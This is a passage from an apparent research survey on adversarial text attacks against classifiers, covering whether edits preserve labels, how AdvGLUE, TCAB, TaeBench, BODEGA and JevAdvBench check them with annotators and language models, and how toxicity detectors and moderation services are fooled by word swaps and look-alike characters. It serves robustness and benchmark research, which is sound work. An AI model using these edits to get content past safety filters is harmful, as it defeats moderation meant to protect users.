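TCAB covers both sentiment and abuse, so it allows a comparison between tasks. Asthana and colleagues had five people rate each of 5,581 edited texts from 1 to 5, where 5 meant strongly positive or strongly toxic. They counted the label as preserved if the median rating was on the correct side of 3. Overall, 67.6% of labels survived, but the rate was 48–52% on the three sentiment datasets and about 81% on all three abuse datasets. For two sets of film reviews and one set of abusive comments, the rates by attack were:

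| Attack | SST-2 | IMDB | Civil Comments (abuse) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | 31% | 45% | 74% |
| TextFooler | 43% | 41% | 80% |
| Genetic | 47% | 53% | 84% |
| FasterGenetic | 48% | 57% | 82% |
| TextBugger (OpenAttack version) | 50% | 46% | 83% |
| HotFlip | 51% | 45% | 81% |
| SememePSO | 52% | 49% | 78% |
| VIPER | 54% | 35% | 80% |
| DeepWordBug | 58% | 80% | 84% |
| Pruthi | 61% | 50% | 79% |
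| IGA | 62% | – | 83% |
| TextBugger (TextAttack version) | 67% | 56% | 85% |

Each rate rests on about 90 texts (45 for IMDB), so differences of ten points or so may be noise.

I doubt that half of the edits reversed the sentiment of these film reviews. DeepWordBug only makes typos, which rarely turn praise into criticism, yet 42% of the labels on SST-2 were still counted as lost. The scoring rule is a more likely explanation for the high figures. A median rating of exactly 3 counted as a lost label, so a text that raters found unclear or lukewarm counted as a failure. Asthana and colleagues report no ratings of the unedited texts, so we don't know how many of those would have failed too. The scoring rule probably also explains much of the difference between TextFooler's 41–43% here and its 85.9% in the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues, whose participants had to choose between positive and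 negative.

The gap between sentiment and abuse is more trustworthy, since the same team used nearly the same procedure for both. Abusive comments tend to be abusive in several places. In one Wikipedia comment in TCAB, TextBugger changed "moron" to "moon", but the comment is still toxic because it goes on to call the same person a fool with little or no brain. A short review often expresses its verdict in a single word, as in "the acting is amateurish", which IGA changed to "the acting is enthusiastic". Zhu and colleagues also found that people judged 88.5% of a sample of their unfiltered edits to toxic comments still toxic.

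An edit can also easily change the correct label for a pair of texts. Besides the MMA questions, AdvGLUE has another doubtful pair, in which both questions originally asked which people "you've never met" have most influenced your life. SememePSO changed "influenced" to "infected" in one of them, but AdvGLUE still labels the two questions as equivalent.

Fact-checking has the same difficulty, because a claim can become false when one detail changes. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) describes an attack that replaces words using a masked language model (as BERT-ATTACK does) or removes them. Human judges found that 7% of its fact-checking examples preserved the original meaning, 63% changed it and 30% were nonsense. Nearly all of these examples targeted a classifier trained to resist attacks, which may have forced the attack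 to make more drastic edits. The judges rated whether the meaning stayed the same, not whether the label did, so 7% probably underestimates the share of examples that kept their correct label.

### What people say when asked about meaning

Attacks designed to replace words with synonyms mostly use words that aren't synonyms in context. In *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, Chiang and Lee (2022) examined 26,600 replacements by PWWS, an attack that takes synonyms from the dictionary WordNet. WordNet lists synonyms separately for each sense of a word, but PWWS draws from all of them. For example, WordNet lists "commend" under the sense of "recommend" used in "I highly recommend it", and "urge" and "advocate" under another sense. Only 20.2% of the replacements matched the sense of the original word, and 75.4% belonged to a different sense.

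Other sources of candidates were worse. Among the 30 nearest words in the vector space that TextFooler uses, Chiang and Lee found an average of 0.22 synonyms with the right sense. Among BERT's top 30 suggestions for a masked word, they found an average of 0.08 such synonyms and 0.06 antonyms. WordNet is a strict standard, since it doesn't list many acceptable replacements as synonyms. The classifier also sorted news stories by topic, and a badly chosen synonym seldom changes a story's topic. So the results explain why attacked texts read so strangely, but they are weak evidence of how many labels are wrong.

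Hauser and colleagues went from single words to whole texts. They showed crowd workers 100 replacements from each of four attacks, with the surrounding words, and asked whether the change preserved the meaning. For TextFooler, the average rating was above "somewhat agree" for 24% of replacements. They then required every replacement in a text to pass. If a share $p$ of replacements is acceptable and a share $p(i)$ of successful attacks replace $i$ words, the share of valid attacks is roughly

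$$\sum_i p(i)\, p^{\,i}.$$

With $p = 0.24$, an attack is valid 24% of the time if it changes one word, 6% if it changes two, and 1% if it changes three. Hauser and colleagues use this calculation to estimate that about 4% of TextFooler attacks and 1% of BAE attacks are valid, which is the basis for their headline claim that 96–99% of attacks do not preserve meaning.

The formula treats the replacements in a text as independent. Hauser and colleagues argue that this makes their estimate too high, because readers tend to judge a text more harshly when it has several changes. But if good replacements cluster in the same texts, the true figure could be much higher than the estimate, up to about 24% for TextFooler. The formula also estimates how many texts keep every word's meaning, and most texts can lose some of that meaning without changing their label.

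### Tightening the attack instead

Morris and colleagues studied how well attacks work when their edits must preserve meaning by human standards. Ten crowd workers rated each edited text on whether the changes preserved the original meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler averaged 3.28, below the minimum of 4 ("agree") that Morris and colleagues propose. They warn that people asked instead whether two texts are "similar" tend to say yes when the texts share most of their words, even if the meanings differ.

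They then raised TextFooler's thresholds until raters agreed on average that the meaning survived. The minimum similarity between a word and its replacement went from 0.5 to 0.9, the minimum similarity between sentences became 0.98 (with a different encoder), and a grammar checker rejected any edit that introduced an error. Against BERT, the attack success rate collapsed:

| Dataset | Meaning rating, before → after | Attack success, before → after |
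|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 3.41 → 4.06 | 85.0% → 13.9% |
| Yelp | 3.05 → 3.94 | 93.2% → 5.3% |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 3.37 → 4.18 | 86.6% → 10.6% |
| SNLI (inference) | not rated | 94.5% → 7.2% |
| MNLI (inference) | not rated | 95.1% → 14.8% |

The word threshold accounted for most of the drop in attack success. Without it, the success rate on IMDB rose back to 87.1%, compared with only 15.0% without the grammar checker.

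Strict thresholds block good edits as well as invalid ones, so the 71 of 85 points lost on IMDB probably didn't all come from invalid edits. In one review, the original TextFooler changed a story "powerful enough" to leave the screen sizzling into one "pompous enough" to do so, which turns praise into criticism. In another, it replaced "a passable date film" with "a presentable date film", which barely changes the verdict. The tightened attack found no successful edit of either review. Hauser and colleagues also object that these thresholds are too strict, because their raters accepted many replacements that fall below them. The success rate with the label intact is probably between 13.9% and 85.0%, and these experiments can't narrow it down much further.

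### AdvGLUE's 90%

The most repeated figure on this subject comes from AdvGLUE. Wang and colleagues state in their abstract that around 90% of the examples they generated either changed the meaning or misled human annotators. They calculate a filter rate for each attack,

$$\text{filter rate} = 1 - \frac{\text{curated attack success rate}}{\text{attack success rate}},$$

where the curated rate counts only successes that survived every filter. On SST-2, SememePSO had a success rate of 89.08% and a curated rate of 8.29%, so the filter rate is $1 - 8.29/89.08$, or about 90.7%. No attack on any task had a curated rate above 10.5%.

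But an example can fail a filter without being invalid. An edit that fools BERT but not RoBERTa, for instance, fails to transfer but can still be a valid adversarial example for BERT. The appendix divides the filter rate by stage. For SememePSO on SST-2, 58.9% of all examples failed to transfer to the other surrogates, 14.7% had too many changed words, 10.5% caused too much disagreement among annotators, and 6.7% received a different label that annotators agreed on. The remaining 9.3% went into the benchmark.

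Averaged over the five word-level attacks, the stages look like this:

| Task | Removed by automatic filters | Removed for low agreement | Removed for changed label | Kept | Changed label, where annotators agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 77.6% | 8.1% | 3.9% | 10.4% | 27% |
| MNLI | 80.8% | 8.6% | 5.0% | 5.6% | 47% |
| RTE | 77.4% | 7.1% | 5.9% | 9.5% | 38% |
| QNLI | 82.1% | 9.2% | 3.3% | 5.4% | 38% |
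| QQP | 84.7% | 5.7% | 4.7% | 4.9% | 49% |

(The last column is calculated from the others: the examples removed for a changed label, divided by those plus the examples kept.)

AdvGLUE gives rougher figures in its main text. Automatic filters removed 60–80% of examples, and of the rest, 30–40% were removed for low annotator agreement and 20–30% because their labels had changed. The appendix figures mostly match these, although the automatic filters removed slightly more (77–85%) and low agreement accounted for up to 52% of the rest on QNLI.

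People confirmed a changed label for only 3–6% of all generated examples. The true share could differ, because automatic filters had removed four-fifths of the examples before annotators saw them. Annotators rejected 53–71% of the examples they did see, depending on the task. This range measures how often people found a fault, but it applies only to edits that had already fooled three models and changed few words. The 90% figure reflects how many examples a benchmark maker has to generate under AdvGLUE's rules.

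The last column also supports the idea that sentiment labels are harder to change by accident than labels for pairs of texts. The kind of edit matters even more. Among SST-2 examples where annotators agreed on a label, the label had changed in 42% of those edited by SememePSO but only 5% of those with TextBugger's typos.

### What wrong labels do to scores

Invalid examples make models look less robust than they are. Take a test with two labels in which a share $v$ of the answers in the key are wrong, and a model that gives the truly correct answer with probability $a$ on every example. Its measured accuracy is

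$$a(1-v) + (1-a)v.$$

If 20% of the labels are wrong, a model that is right 90% of the time scores 74%, one that is right 95% of the time scores 77%, and a perfect model scores 80%. The gap between the first two models shrinks from five points to three. If half the labels are wrong, all models score 50%, and if more than half are wrong, better models get lower scores.

The formula helps explain GPT-4's strangely low score of 23.1% on the QQP examples in AdvGLUE++. If GPT-4's true accuracy there were 92.2%, the same as its score on AdvGLUE's QQP examples, about 82% of the pairs would need wrong labels to account for the low score alone. That is well above the 49% in the table, though AdvGLUE++ didn't limit how many words could be changed, which may have led to more wrong labels. Wrong labels probably explain a good part of the low score but not all of it.

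In a live attack, each invalid edit that changes the model's answer counts as a successful attack. Removing these edits afterwards can overcorrect, because a search like TextFooler's stops as soon as the answer changes and might have found a valid edit if it had continued. Newer benchmarks for typed decision models check the labels. *JevAdvBench* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes only the 5,586 edited versions that a review found to preserve the correct answer, and Lan and colleagues report that such checks substantially reduced the measured success of their attacks.

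## How do human annotators check that a label is preserved?

Benchmark makers decide whether an edited text has kept its label by asking several people and applying a rule to their answers. The choice of people, question and rule affects which texts enter the benchmark and how well humans appear to do on it. Wang and colleagues describe the procedure for AdvGLUE in unusual detail.

### AdvGLUE's procedure

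For each task, Wang and colleagues recruited 100 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Each worker read instructions with at least two examples per label, then labelled 20 ordinary GLUE texts and saw the correct answer after each one. Workers who got at least 17 right could go on to the edited texts, at twice the pay. The number who qualified ranged from 33 for MNLI to 70 for SST-2.

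These workers labelled edited texts in batches of ten, all from the same attack, and five workers labelled each text. A text entered the benchmark if at least four of the five chose its original label. One film review passed, so at least four workers must have understood it as criticism, even though BERT-ATTACK had changed "far less funny than the original" to "far smaller funny than the original".

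The entrance test keeps out most people who guess, but it lets through many mediocre annotators. On a task with two labels, a guesser gets the 17 or more right answers needed to pass about once in 800 attempts, while someone who is right 80% of the time passes 41% of the time. This may be why the qualified MNLI workers averaged only 80.4%, below the pass mark, on another 100 unedited texts. The SST-2 workers averaged 89.2%, and their majority vote was right on 95.0%.

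### Other questions and other rules

Zhu and colleagues used an in-house team for TaeBench. Three annotators judged whether each text was toxic, and a fourth decided when they disagreed. The guidelines required them to apply a written definition of "toxic" instead of their own, and it covered even requests for sex tips. This probably reduces disagreement, but the answers then depend on a definition that may differ from the one used for the original labels.

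The TaeBench team also checked only samples, taking 200 texts from each stage of an otherwise automatic filter. They judged 94.2% of the final sample toxic. Given the sample size, the true share is probably between 91% and 97%, so roughly 7,000 to 24,000 of the dataset's 264,672 texts may be wrongly labeled toxic.

The Tibetan benchmark in *Human-in-the-Loop Generation of Adversarial Texts* required all three annotators to rate an edit 4 or 5. They rated how much the edit altered the "appearance or semantics" of the text, on a scale that does not mention the label. Taken literally, the scale allows a 5 for an edit that changes the meaning, if the annotator cannot see the edit after five seconds of careful looking. In English, changing "not" to "now" alters one letter and can turn criticism into praise. The risk is greater in Tibetan script, where many syllables look alike and one of the three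 attacks is designed to swap them.

For TCAB, Asthana and colleagues showed workers only the edited text and used the median rating to measure their attacks, not to filter the texts. In *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers*, Roth, Jauregi Unanue and colleagues (2024) also showed the original. Three of the researchers judged whether edited financial news still had the same sentiment from an investor's point of view, without knowing which method had produced each edit. By majority vote, 59% of the edits by their own attack kept the label, compared with 50% for a rival attack, though they started from only 41 sentences.

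Annotators notice a changed label more easily when they can see the original text. They also learn what a garbled text used to mean, which an ordinary reader of the edited version wouldn't know.

### What the voting rule lets through

Suppose each annotator gives a text its original label with probability $p$, independently of the others. The chance that at least four of five do so is

$$5p^4(1-p) + p^5.$$

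The same assumption gives the chances for the other rules. (For the Tibetan benchmark, $p$ is the chance of a 4 or 5. For TCAB, it is the chance of a rating on the correct side of 3.)

| Chance that one annotator accepts the text | AdvGLUE: four of five | TaeBench: three and an adjudicator | Tibetan: all three | TCAB: median of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 92% | 97% | 73% | 99% |
| 0.7 | 53% | 78% | 34% | 84% |
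| 0.5 | 19% | 50% | 13% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 0.05% | 2.8% | 0.1% | 0.9% |

AdvGLUE's rule is very good at removing texts whose label has clearly changed. It also discards nearly half of the texts that 70% of readers would label correctly, and these are often hard but valid examples. If every ordinary, unedited MNLI pair were as hard as the average one, which about 80% of readers label correctly, the rule would discard a quarter of them.

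The rule also lets some ambiguous texts through by chance. If 100 edited texts included 50 that are clear ($p=0.9$), 30 that are ambiguous ($p=0.5$) and 20 with a changed label ($p=0.1$), the rule would keep about 46 of the clear texts, six of the ambiguous ones and almost certainly none of those with a changed label. Ambiguous texts would then make up 11% of the benchmark.

In the TaeBench column, the adjudicator is assumed to be no more reliable than the other three annotators. The procedure then accepts exactly as many texts as a simple majority of three would, so an adjudicator helps only if they are more careful or better informed than the others.

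Votes aren't fully independent, because annotators can share a reason for an unexpected answer. AdvGLUE's mislabelled pair of questions about learning martial arts at 24 got at least four votes for "not equivalent". If each annotator independently had a 10% chance of choosing that label, this would happen about once in 2,200 tries. More likely, several annotators noticed that the attack had turned one question into a statement, "You can learn MMA at 24?", and decided that a statement couldn't be equivalent to a question.

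Strict voting also changes the mix of attacks in a benchmark. Of the SST-2 examples that reached AdvGLUE's annotators, low agreement removed about 40% of those edited by SememePSO but only 18% of those with TextBugger's typos. This is one reason AdvGLUE has so many typos.

### Fleiss' kappa

Researchers usually summarise how well annotators agree with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for the agreement that would occur by chance. For each text, take every pair of annotators and calculate the share of pairs that gave the same label. Call the average of these shares $\bar{P}$. The agreement expected by chance, $P_e$, is the sum of the squares of the labels' overall shares, so it is 0.5 if half the votes are positive and half are negative. Then

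$$\kappa = \frac{\bar{P} - P_e}{1 - P_e}.$$

Kappa is 1 if annotators always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as they would by chance. Wang and colleagues call values from 0.4 to 0.6 moderate agreement and 0.6 to 0.8 substantial agreement.

For example, suppose five annotators, who form ten pairs, label six reviews:

| Review | Positive votes | Negative votes | Pairs that agree |
|---|---|---|---|
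| A | 5 | 0 | 10 of 10 |
| B | 4 | 1 | 6 of 10 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 4 of 10 |
| D | 2 | 3 | 4 of 10 |
| E | 1 | 4 | 6 of 10 |
| F | 0 | 5 | 10 of 10 |

Here $\bar{P}$ is 0.67 and $P_e$ is 0.5, so kappa is 0.33. Deleting C and D, the two reviews without four matching votes, raises $\bar{P}$ to 0.8 and kappa to 0.60, although no annotator has changed a vote.

Kappa rises whenever a benchmark maker deletes texts for low agreement and the balance of labels stays the same. With five annotators, at most four of the ten pairs agree on a text that fails the four-vote test, and at least six agree on a text that passes, so deleting the failures raises average agreement. If the two labels are equally common among the remaining votes, the rule guarantees a kappa of at least 0.2. Kappa can fall only if the remaining labels become much more lopsided, because that raises the agreement expected by chance. This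 probably explains why kappa for the T3 attack on question pairs in AdvGLUE fell from 0.25 before filtering to 0.10 after it.

For whole tasks, kappa rose every time:

| Task | Unedited texts | Edited, before human filtering | Edited, after human filtering | "Human accuracy" after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.52 | 87% |
| MNLI | 0.62 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 89% |
| RTE | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.66 | 92% |
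| QNLI | 0.68 | 0.11 | 0.44 | 85% |
| QQP | 0.69 | 0.30 | 0.51 | 89% |

Wang and colleagues point out that kappa after filtering averages near 0.6, comparable to well-regarded datasets. This is weak evidence of quality, because the filtering rule itself produces much of the increase. The first two columns are more informative because those texts had not yet been selected for agreement. They show that the edits made it much harder for people to agree on labels, especially for QNLI. On SST-2, agreement on the filtered texts is still well below agreement on ordinary reviews, even though the filter removed every text with two dissenters.

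### The trouble with "human accuracy"

The last column of the table is a poor human baseline for models because of how it was calculated. For each text, Wang and colleagues chose one of the five annotators at random and compared that person's answer with the majority label, which was based partly on that same answer. Every text in the benchmark has at least four matching votes, so a randomly chosen annotator agrees with the majority at least 80% of the time on average, no matter how hard the texts are.

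Even annotators who flipped coins would do well by this measure. With two labels, coin flips produce one unanimous text for every five texts with a single dissenter among those that pass the filter. The expected "human accuracy" is therefore

$$\frac{1 \times 100\% + 5 \times 80\%}{6} = 83\%.$$

The reported figures are 87% for SST-2 and 85% for QNLI, only a few points higher.

We can estimate how a new reader would do. If all kept texts are equally hard and each annotator gives the original label with probability $p$, the expected "human accuracy" is $(4-3p)/(5-4p)$. Setting this to 87% gives $p = 0.73$. If some texts are harder than others, the estimate for a new reader is even lower. So someone who had not taken part in the filtering would probably agree with AdvGLUE's label on no more than about three-quarters of the filtered SST-2 texts. ALBERT, the best model on AdvGLUE's SST-2 examples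 in 2021, scored 66.8%. That looks far behind humans if they score 87%, but not if they score 73%. (The comparison is rough because the model's score also covers distractions and templates that skipped the human check.)

### A fair human baseline

A fair baseline needs annotators who did not help choose the texts or set the labels. Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) used such annotators in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*. Their dataset, ChaosNLI, has 100 new labels for each of 3,113 sentence pairs from MNLI and SNLI, an older dataset for the same task. They chose pairs on which only three of the five original annotators had agreed. To measure human performance, they had a separate group give another 100 labels to each of 200 SNLI pairs and 200 MNLI pairs. This group's collective answer matched the first group's majority on 94% of the SNLI pairs and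 86% of the MNLI pairs.

These figures compare one crowd with another, and a crowd usually does better than an individual. In AdvGLUE's test on unedited film reviews, the majority vote was nearly six points more accurate than the average worker. Benchmark makers should therefore report both accuracies, or at least say which one they compare models with.

The baseline also needs unedited texts mixed in with the edited ones, because people make mistakes on ordinary texts too. Mixing them keeps annotators from knowing which texts have been attacked. AdvGLUE's workers saw ten texts in a row from one attack and could have learned its patterns, for instance that a nonsensical word usually replaces a similar word that makes sense. Dyrmishi and colleagues avoided this by mixing edited and unedited reviews.

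Finally, benchmark makers have to check that annotators stay attentive. Nie and colleagues could not use agreement to check this because they had chosen texts on which careful people might disagree. Instead, they collected easy pairs on which more than 95% of 50 annotators gave the same answer. They used five of these as an entrance test, which 40% of workers failed. After that, they hid pairs from the same set among the real ones, at a rate of about one in ten, and blocked workers whose accuracy on them fell below 75% or who got four in a row wrong. AdvGLUE describes no checks after the initial training.

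### Is disagreement an error?

AdvGLUE's rule treats a text on which people disagree as a bad test example. This is practical, because a benchmark with one correct answer per text can't score a model fairly when readers disagree. But people sometimes disagree because a text has two reasonable readings, and more careful annotators would not resolve that disagreement.

One SNLI pair describes a woman sitting on a bench wearing headphones, and annotators had to judge whether it follows that she is listening to music. Three of the five original annotators said yes, but when Nie and colleagues asked 100 people, 93 said that it might or might not be true. Asking more people did not always settle the label, though. The 100 annotators split 50 to 50 on whether someone gliding with a huge parachute "is falling to safety". Overall, the new majority differed from the old one for 25% of the SNLI pairs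 and 32% of the MNLI pairs.

Nie and colleagues argue that disagreement like this is part of the task. They found that the best models of 2020 were right about 90% of the time on the pairs where human agreement was highest and only about 50% of the time where it was lowest. They question whether it makes sense to keep raising scores on the second group, where a model has to guess which label narrowly got the most votes. They suggest comparing the model's probabilities with the shares of people who chose each label. By this measure, every model they tested on the MNLI pairs did worse than a baseline that gave all three labels equal probability.

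Deleting contested texts makes a benchmark easier because it removes many of the examples that models get wrong. However, many of those errors gave little information about the models.

Some disagreement is error, though. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) separated error from genuine disagreement by asking annotators to reconsider. Four annotators labelled 500 of the MNLI pairs from ChaosNLI and wrote a one-sentence explanation for every label they chose. At least a month later, they judged whether each explanation made sense, including their own, without being told who had written it. A label counted as an error if nobody who had chosen it still accepted their own explanation.

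By this definition, 37.6% of the pairs had at least one wrong label. Yet an average of 1.50 labels per pair survived, down from 1.76, so much of the disagreement remained after people had withdrawn their mistakes. (These pairs were chosen because people disagreed on them, so both figures would be lower for typical texts.)

The results of even this method can be disputed. In one pair, annotators had to judge whether a newspaper insert can cost as much as $5, given that it might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents. One annotator labeled the pair a contradiction and later rejected that label, but two of the other three accepted it. Weber-Genzel and colleagues count the label as an error because the annotator who chose it later rejected it. If they had relied on the other annotators instead, they would have counted it as a legitimate reading.

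Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, divide an annotator's error into three parts: the difficulty of the text, the annotator's lasting habits or lack of expertise, and temporary lapses from causes such as fatigue. They found evidence of all three in the VariErr data. A benchmark maker can correct for lapses by asking again and can replace unsuitable annotators, but neither step makes an ambiguous text clear. With only one vote from each of five annotators, it's impossible to tell which of these problems caused a disagreement, so AdvGLUE's rule deletes the text in every case.

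Chew and colleagues also consider tasks such as judging hate speech or sentiment, where annotators may give different but valid answers. This suggests another definition of label preservation, based on whether an edit changes how people answer. Suppose 60% of readers call a review positive both before and after an edit. The edit has apparently not changed the sentiment, but the edited review has only a 34% chance of passing the four-of-five rule, because the original was already ambiguous.

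The obstacle is annotators' time. Even with 100 labels for each version, the 60% would be uncertain by about ten percentage points either way. Annotators for the SNLI and MNLI parts of ChaosNLI typically took 10 to 13 seconds per label, so labelling both versions would take 35 to 45 minutes per text, compared with about one minute for five votes. The VariErr method took about 20 minutes per pair. At these rates, a benchmark maker could study a few hundred contested texts closely but would need a simpler vote for the thousands of others.

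## Can language models do the checking?

The attacks behind TaeBench produced 936,742 edited texts, of which 475,248 were distinct. Collecting five votes on a text takes about a minute, so labelling just the distinct texts by hand would take nearly 8,000 hours, or about four years of full-time work. Zhu and colleagues therefore left most of the decisions to software and had people check samples.

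Software can check a label in three ways. A similarity score compares the edited text with its original. A trained label filter is a classifier the benchmark's makers train on edited texts with human labels. A language model can be prompted to answer a question such as whether a text is toxic, or whether the original label still holds after an edit.

### Similarity as part of the score

Attacks such as TextFooler require a minimum similarity, but there is no obvious place to set the minimum. Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion (2024), in *Verifying the robustness of automatic credibility assessment*, get around this with BODEGA, a benchmark that has no threshold and makes similarity part of the score instead. Its classifiers have to recognise hyperpartisan news, propaganda, false claims and rumours. An edit $x'$ of a text $x$ scores

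$$\text{Con}(x,x') \times \text{Sem}(x,x') \times \text{Char}(x,x').$$

Con is 1 if the classifier's answer changed and 0 if it did not. Sem comes from BLEURT, a model that rates from 0 to 1 how close two sentences are in meaning. Its training data included contradictions, so it should be better than BERTScore at noticing a negation. Char is

$$1 - \frac{\text{edit distance}}{\text{length of the longer text}},$$

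where the edit distance is the smallest number of characters that one has to add, delete or replace to get from one text to the other. The average over all attacked texts measures how good the attack is.

One propaganda sentence in BODEGA begins "Despite the hysteria of the left" and calls the Trump administration firm with Russia. BERT-ATTACK tried 26 versions and fooled the classifier by changing "Despite" to "Given". That takes six character edits in a sentence of 131 characters, so Char is about 0.95. The new word reverses the logic of the sentence, but the loaded phrase "hysteria of the left" remains, so "propaganda" is still the right label. On a fact-checking task, reversing the logic could easily have changed the correct label, and Char would have been the same.

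In 2024 six teams competed to attack classifiers, with BODEGA scores deciding the ranking. Przybyła, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Overview of the CLEF-2024 CheckThat! Lab Task 6*, also asked people to judge 100 successful fact-checking edits from each team. All of these edits had fooled a classifier whose training included adversarial examples. The last column below multiplies the share of texts on which an attack succeeded by the share of its successes that kept their meaning:

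| Team | Main kind of edit | BODEGA score | Attack succeeded | Sem | Meaning kept, according to people | Succeeded and kept meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextTrojaners | words, by context | 0.82 | 100% | 0.84 | 7% | 7% |
| OpenFact | words | 0.80 | 100% | 0.82 | 11% | 11% |
| TurQUaz | look-alike letters, split words | 0.71 | 100% | 0.75 | 62% | 62% |
| Palöri | words, by context | 0.66 | 100% | 0.68 | 14% | 14% |
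| MMU_NLP | look-alike letters, some words | 0.51 | 68% | 0.78 | 96% | 65% |
| SINAI | look-alike letters | 0.44 | 50% | 0.89 | 99% | 50% |

(TextTrojaners entered BeamAttack, whose 7% came up earlier.)

The two teams with the highest BODEGA scores, TextTrojaners and OpenFact, did worst with human judges. SINAI's low BODEGA score is partly fair, since its attack failed on half of the texts, but TextTrojaners and OpenFact still rank lowest in the last column, which accounts for such failures. Sem alone isn't much help either, since TextTrojaners scored 0.84 and MMU_NLP 0.78, even though MMU_NLP's edits preserved meaning 14 times as often.

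The organisers chose fact-checking for this test because small changes matter so much there. OpenFact's edits, for instance, changed times and places. Six of the twelve annotators came from the competing teams, and agreement between the first two annotators of each pair was only moderate (a kappa of 0.52). These are reasons to distrust a ten-point difference between teams, but not a difference of 89 points. Chiang and Lee came to a similar conclusion about the similarity and grammar checks built into word-substitution attacks, calling them "highly insufficient" for detecting invalid examples.

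### TaeBench's filters

Zhu and colleagues used similarity only inside the attacks, then filtered the output by its label. They ran 25 attack recipes against three small BERT-type toxicity detectors, starting from Wikipedia discussion comments and tweets. Twenty are variants of one attack, ToxicTrap, which supplied two-thirds of the raw examples.

The filtering had four steps. The first removed exact duplicates. Then a grammar checker, LanguageTool, removed texts with errors such as a verb that doesn't agree with its subject. Next, a classifier trained on 2,370 human-labelled edits removed texts that read unnaturally. The last step kept only texts that two models both classified as toxic. One was a RoBERTa classifier trained on human-labelled edits, and the other was Mistral-7B, a small language model from 2023 that was given five worked examples in its prompt.

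Human samples of 200 texts per stage give an idea of what each step did:

| Stage | Texts left | Toxic, according to people | Natural, according to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw output | 936,742 | 88.5% | 79.6% |
| Duplicates removed | 475,248 | 88.8% | 81.6% |
| Bad grammar removed | 425,048 | 88.7% | 80.9% |
| Unnatural texts removed | 401,782 | 88.0% | 85.3% |
| Non-toxic texts removed | 264,672 | 94.2% | 86.0% |

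The first three steps removed more than half a million texts without noticeably changing the toxic share. This fits the finding that fluent edits are no more likely than other edits to keep their label. The last step raised the share by about six points, but with samples this small, the real improvement could be anywhere from one to 12 points.

The improvement came with the loss of many good examples, the texts that really were toxic. If the samples are representative, there were about 353,000 toxic texts before the last step and 249,000 after it, so about 104,000 (give or take 20,000) of the 137,110 texts it removed were toxic. The step removed roughly three toxic texts for every non-toxic one, and still left about a third of the non-toxic ones in place.

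One reason is that Mistral-7B was a weak judge, with an accuracy of 76%. It was also prompted to look for "rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language", whereas the human annotators' definition of toxicity included threats, propaganda and sexual requests, which can be polite. A newer model with the annotators' definition in its prompt would probably discard fewer good examples.

The naturalness filter may also remove edits that matter in practice. Under the guidelines, annotators treat character replacements that seem meant to disguise the meaning as a sign of unnatural text, but a user whose insult was blocked would make exactly this kind of edit.

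### A ceiling on the scores

About 5.8% of TaeBench's "toxic" texts are not toxic, according to the final human sample, so even a perfect detector would appear to miss that share. The sampling margin is about three points, so the detector's apparent miss rate could be from 2.6% to 9.1%.

Zhu and colleagues tested four detectors. They also attacked harmless texts to make detectors flag them by mistake, and added the results to an extended version called TaeBench+. For the Wikipedia comments, the error rates were:

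| Detector | Toxic originals missed | TaeBench examples missed | Edited harmless comments flagged | Average accuracy on the two edited sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeMo Guardrails (with GPT-3.5) | – | 8.9% | 60.3% | 65.4% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 24.1% | 21.7% | 33.4% | 72.5% |
| detoxify | 9.1% | 36.2% | 81.3% | 41.2% |
| Llama Guard | 43.8% | 77.2% | 3.5% | 59.6% |

(The last column is calculated from the two before it. All four detectors are old by now, so the figures say more about the benchmark than about today's moderation systems.)

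NeMo Guardrails had the lowest miss rate, 8.94%, and part of it comes from wrong labels. How large a part depends on how the detector treats texts that aren't toxic. Let $v$ be the share of wrong labels, $m$ the detector's true miss rate, and $f$ the share of non-toxic texts that it flags. The measured miss rate is then

$$(1-v)\,m + v\,(1-f).$$

NeMo Guardrails flagged 60.3% of the edited harmless comments. If it flags the mislabelled texts in TaeBench at the same rate, they account for 2.3 points of its 8.9% measured miss rate, and its true miss rate is about 7.0%. If it never flagged a harmless text, they would account for 5.8 points, and its true miss rate would be 3.3%. Its tendency to flag too much lowers its measured miss rate, because flagging a mislabelled harmless text counts as a correct detection.

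A program that labels every text toxic would score 0% on TaeBench, the best possible result, and beat a perfect detector. The harmless examples in TaeBench+ are meant to correct for this, and when both error rates are weighted equally, OpenAI's service moves ahead of NeMo Guardrails. However, the test set has only 1,575 harmless comments, against 38,539 toxic ones, and the labels on the harmless comments may be less reliable. The label filter kept 66% of the edited toxic texts that reached it but only 10% of the edited harmless texts. Either nine in ten of those edited harmless texts really had become toxic, or the same kinds of edits misled both the filter's models and the detectors.

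Another oddity in the figures for OpenAI's service is that it missed fewer of the edited comments than of the originals. Selection probably explains this. TaeBench included an edited text only if the surrogate had correctly classified the original as toxic and two more models still classified the edited version as toxic. Comments with borderline or veiled insults were therefore unlikely to be included.

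### JevAdvBench's three-stage review

By 2026 benchmark makers had much better models for checking. Hu and colleagues used them for JevAdvBench, which tests typed decision models with 862 questions from 71 scenarios, such as sorting a customer's support request. DeepSeek Flash, a language model, proposes up to 24 edits per round, and Jev's answers guide the next round. DeepSeek Flash is instructed to keep the correct answer unchanged, but it sometimes adds a fact that changes the answer.

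The attacks produced 7,802 candidates. Reordering the options or the evidence can't change the correct answer, so these variants needed no review by a model. A simple rule removed 135 others in which a new "wrong" option repeated the correct one. The rest went through three stages:

1. DeepSeek Flash gets the original, the reference answer and the edit, and judges three times whether the answer still holds. The majority decides. This removed 890 variants.
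2. Variants that fooled any of the tested models get a second review under stricter criteria. For example, text that an attack has inserted into the passage in question now counts as a change.
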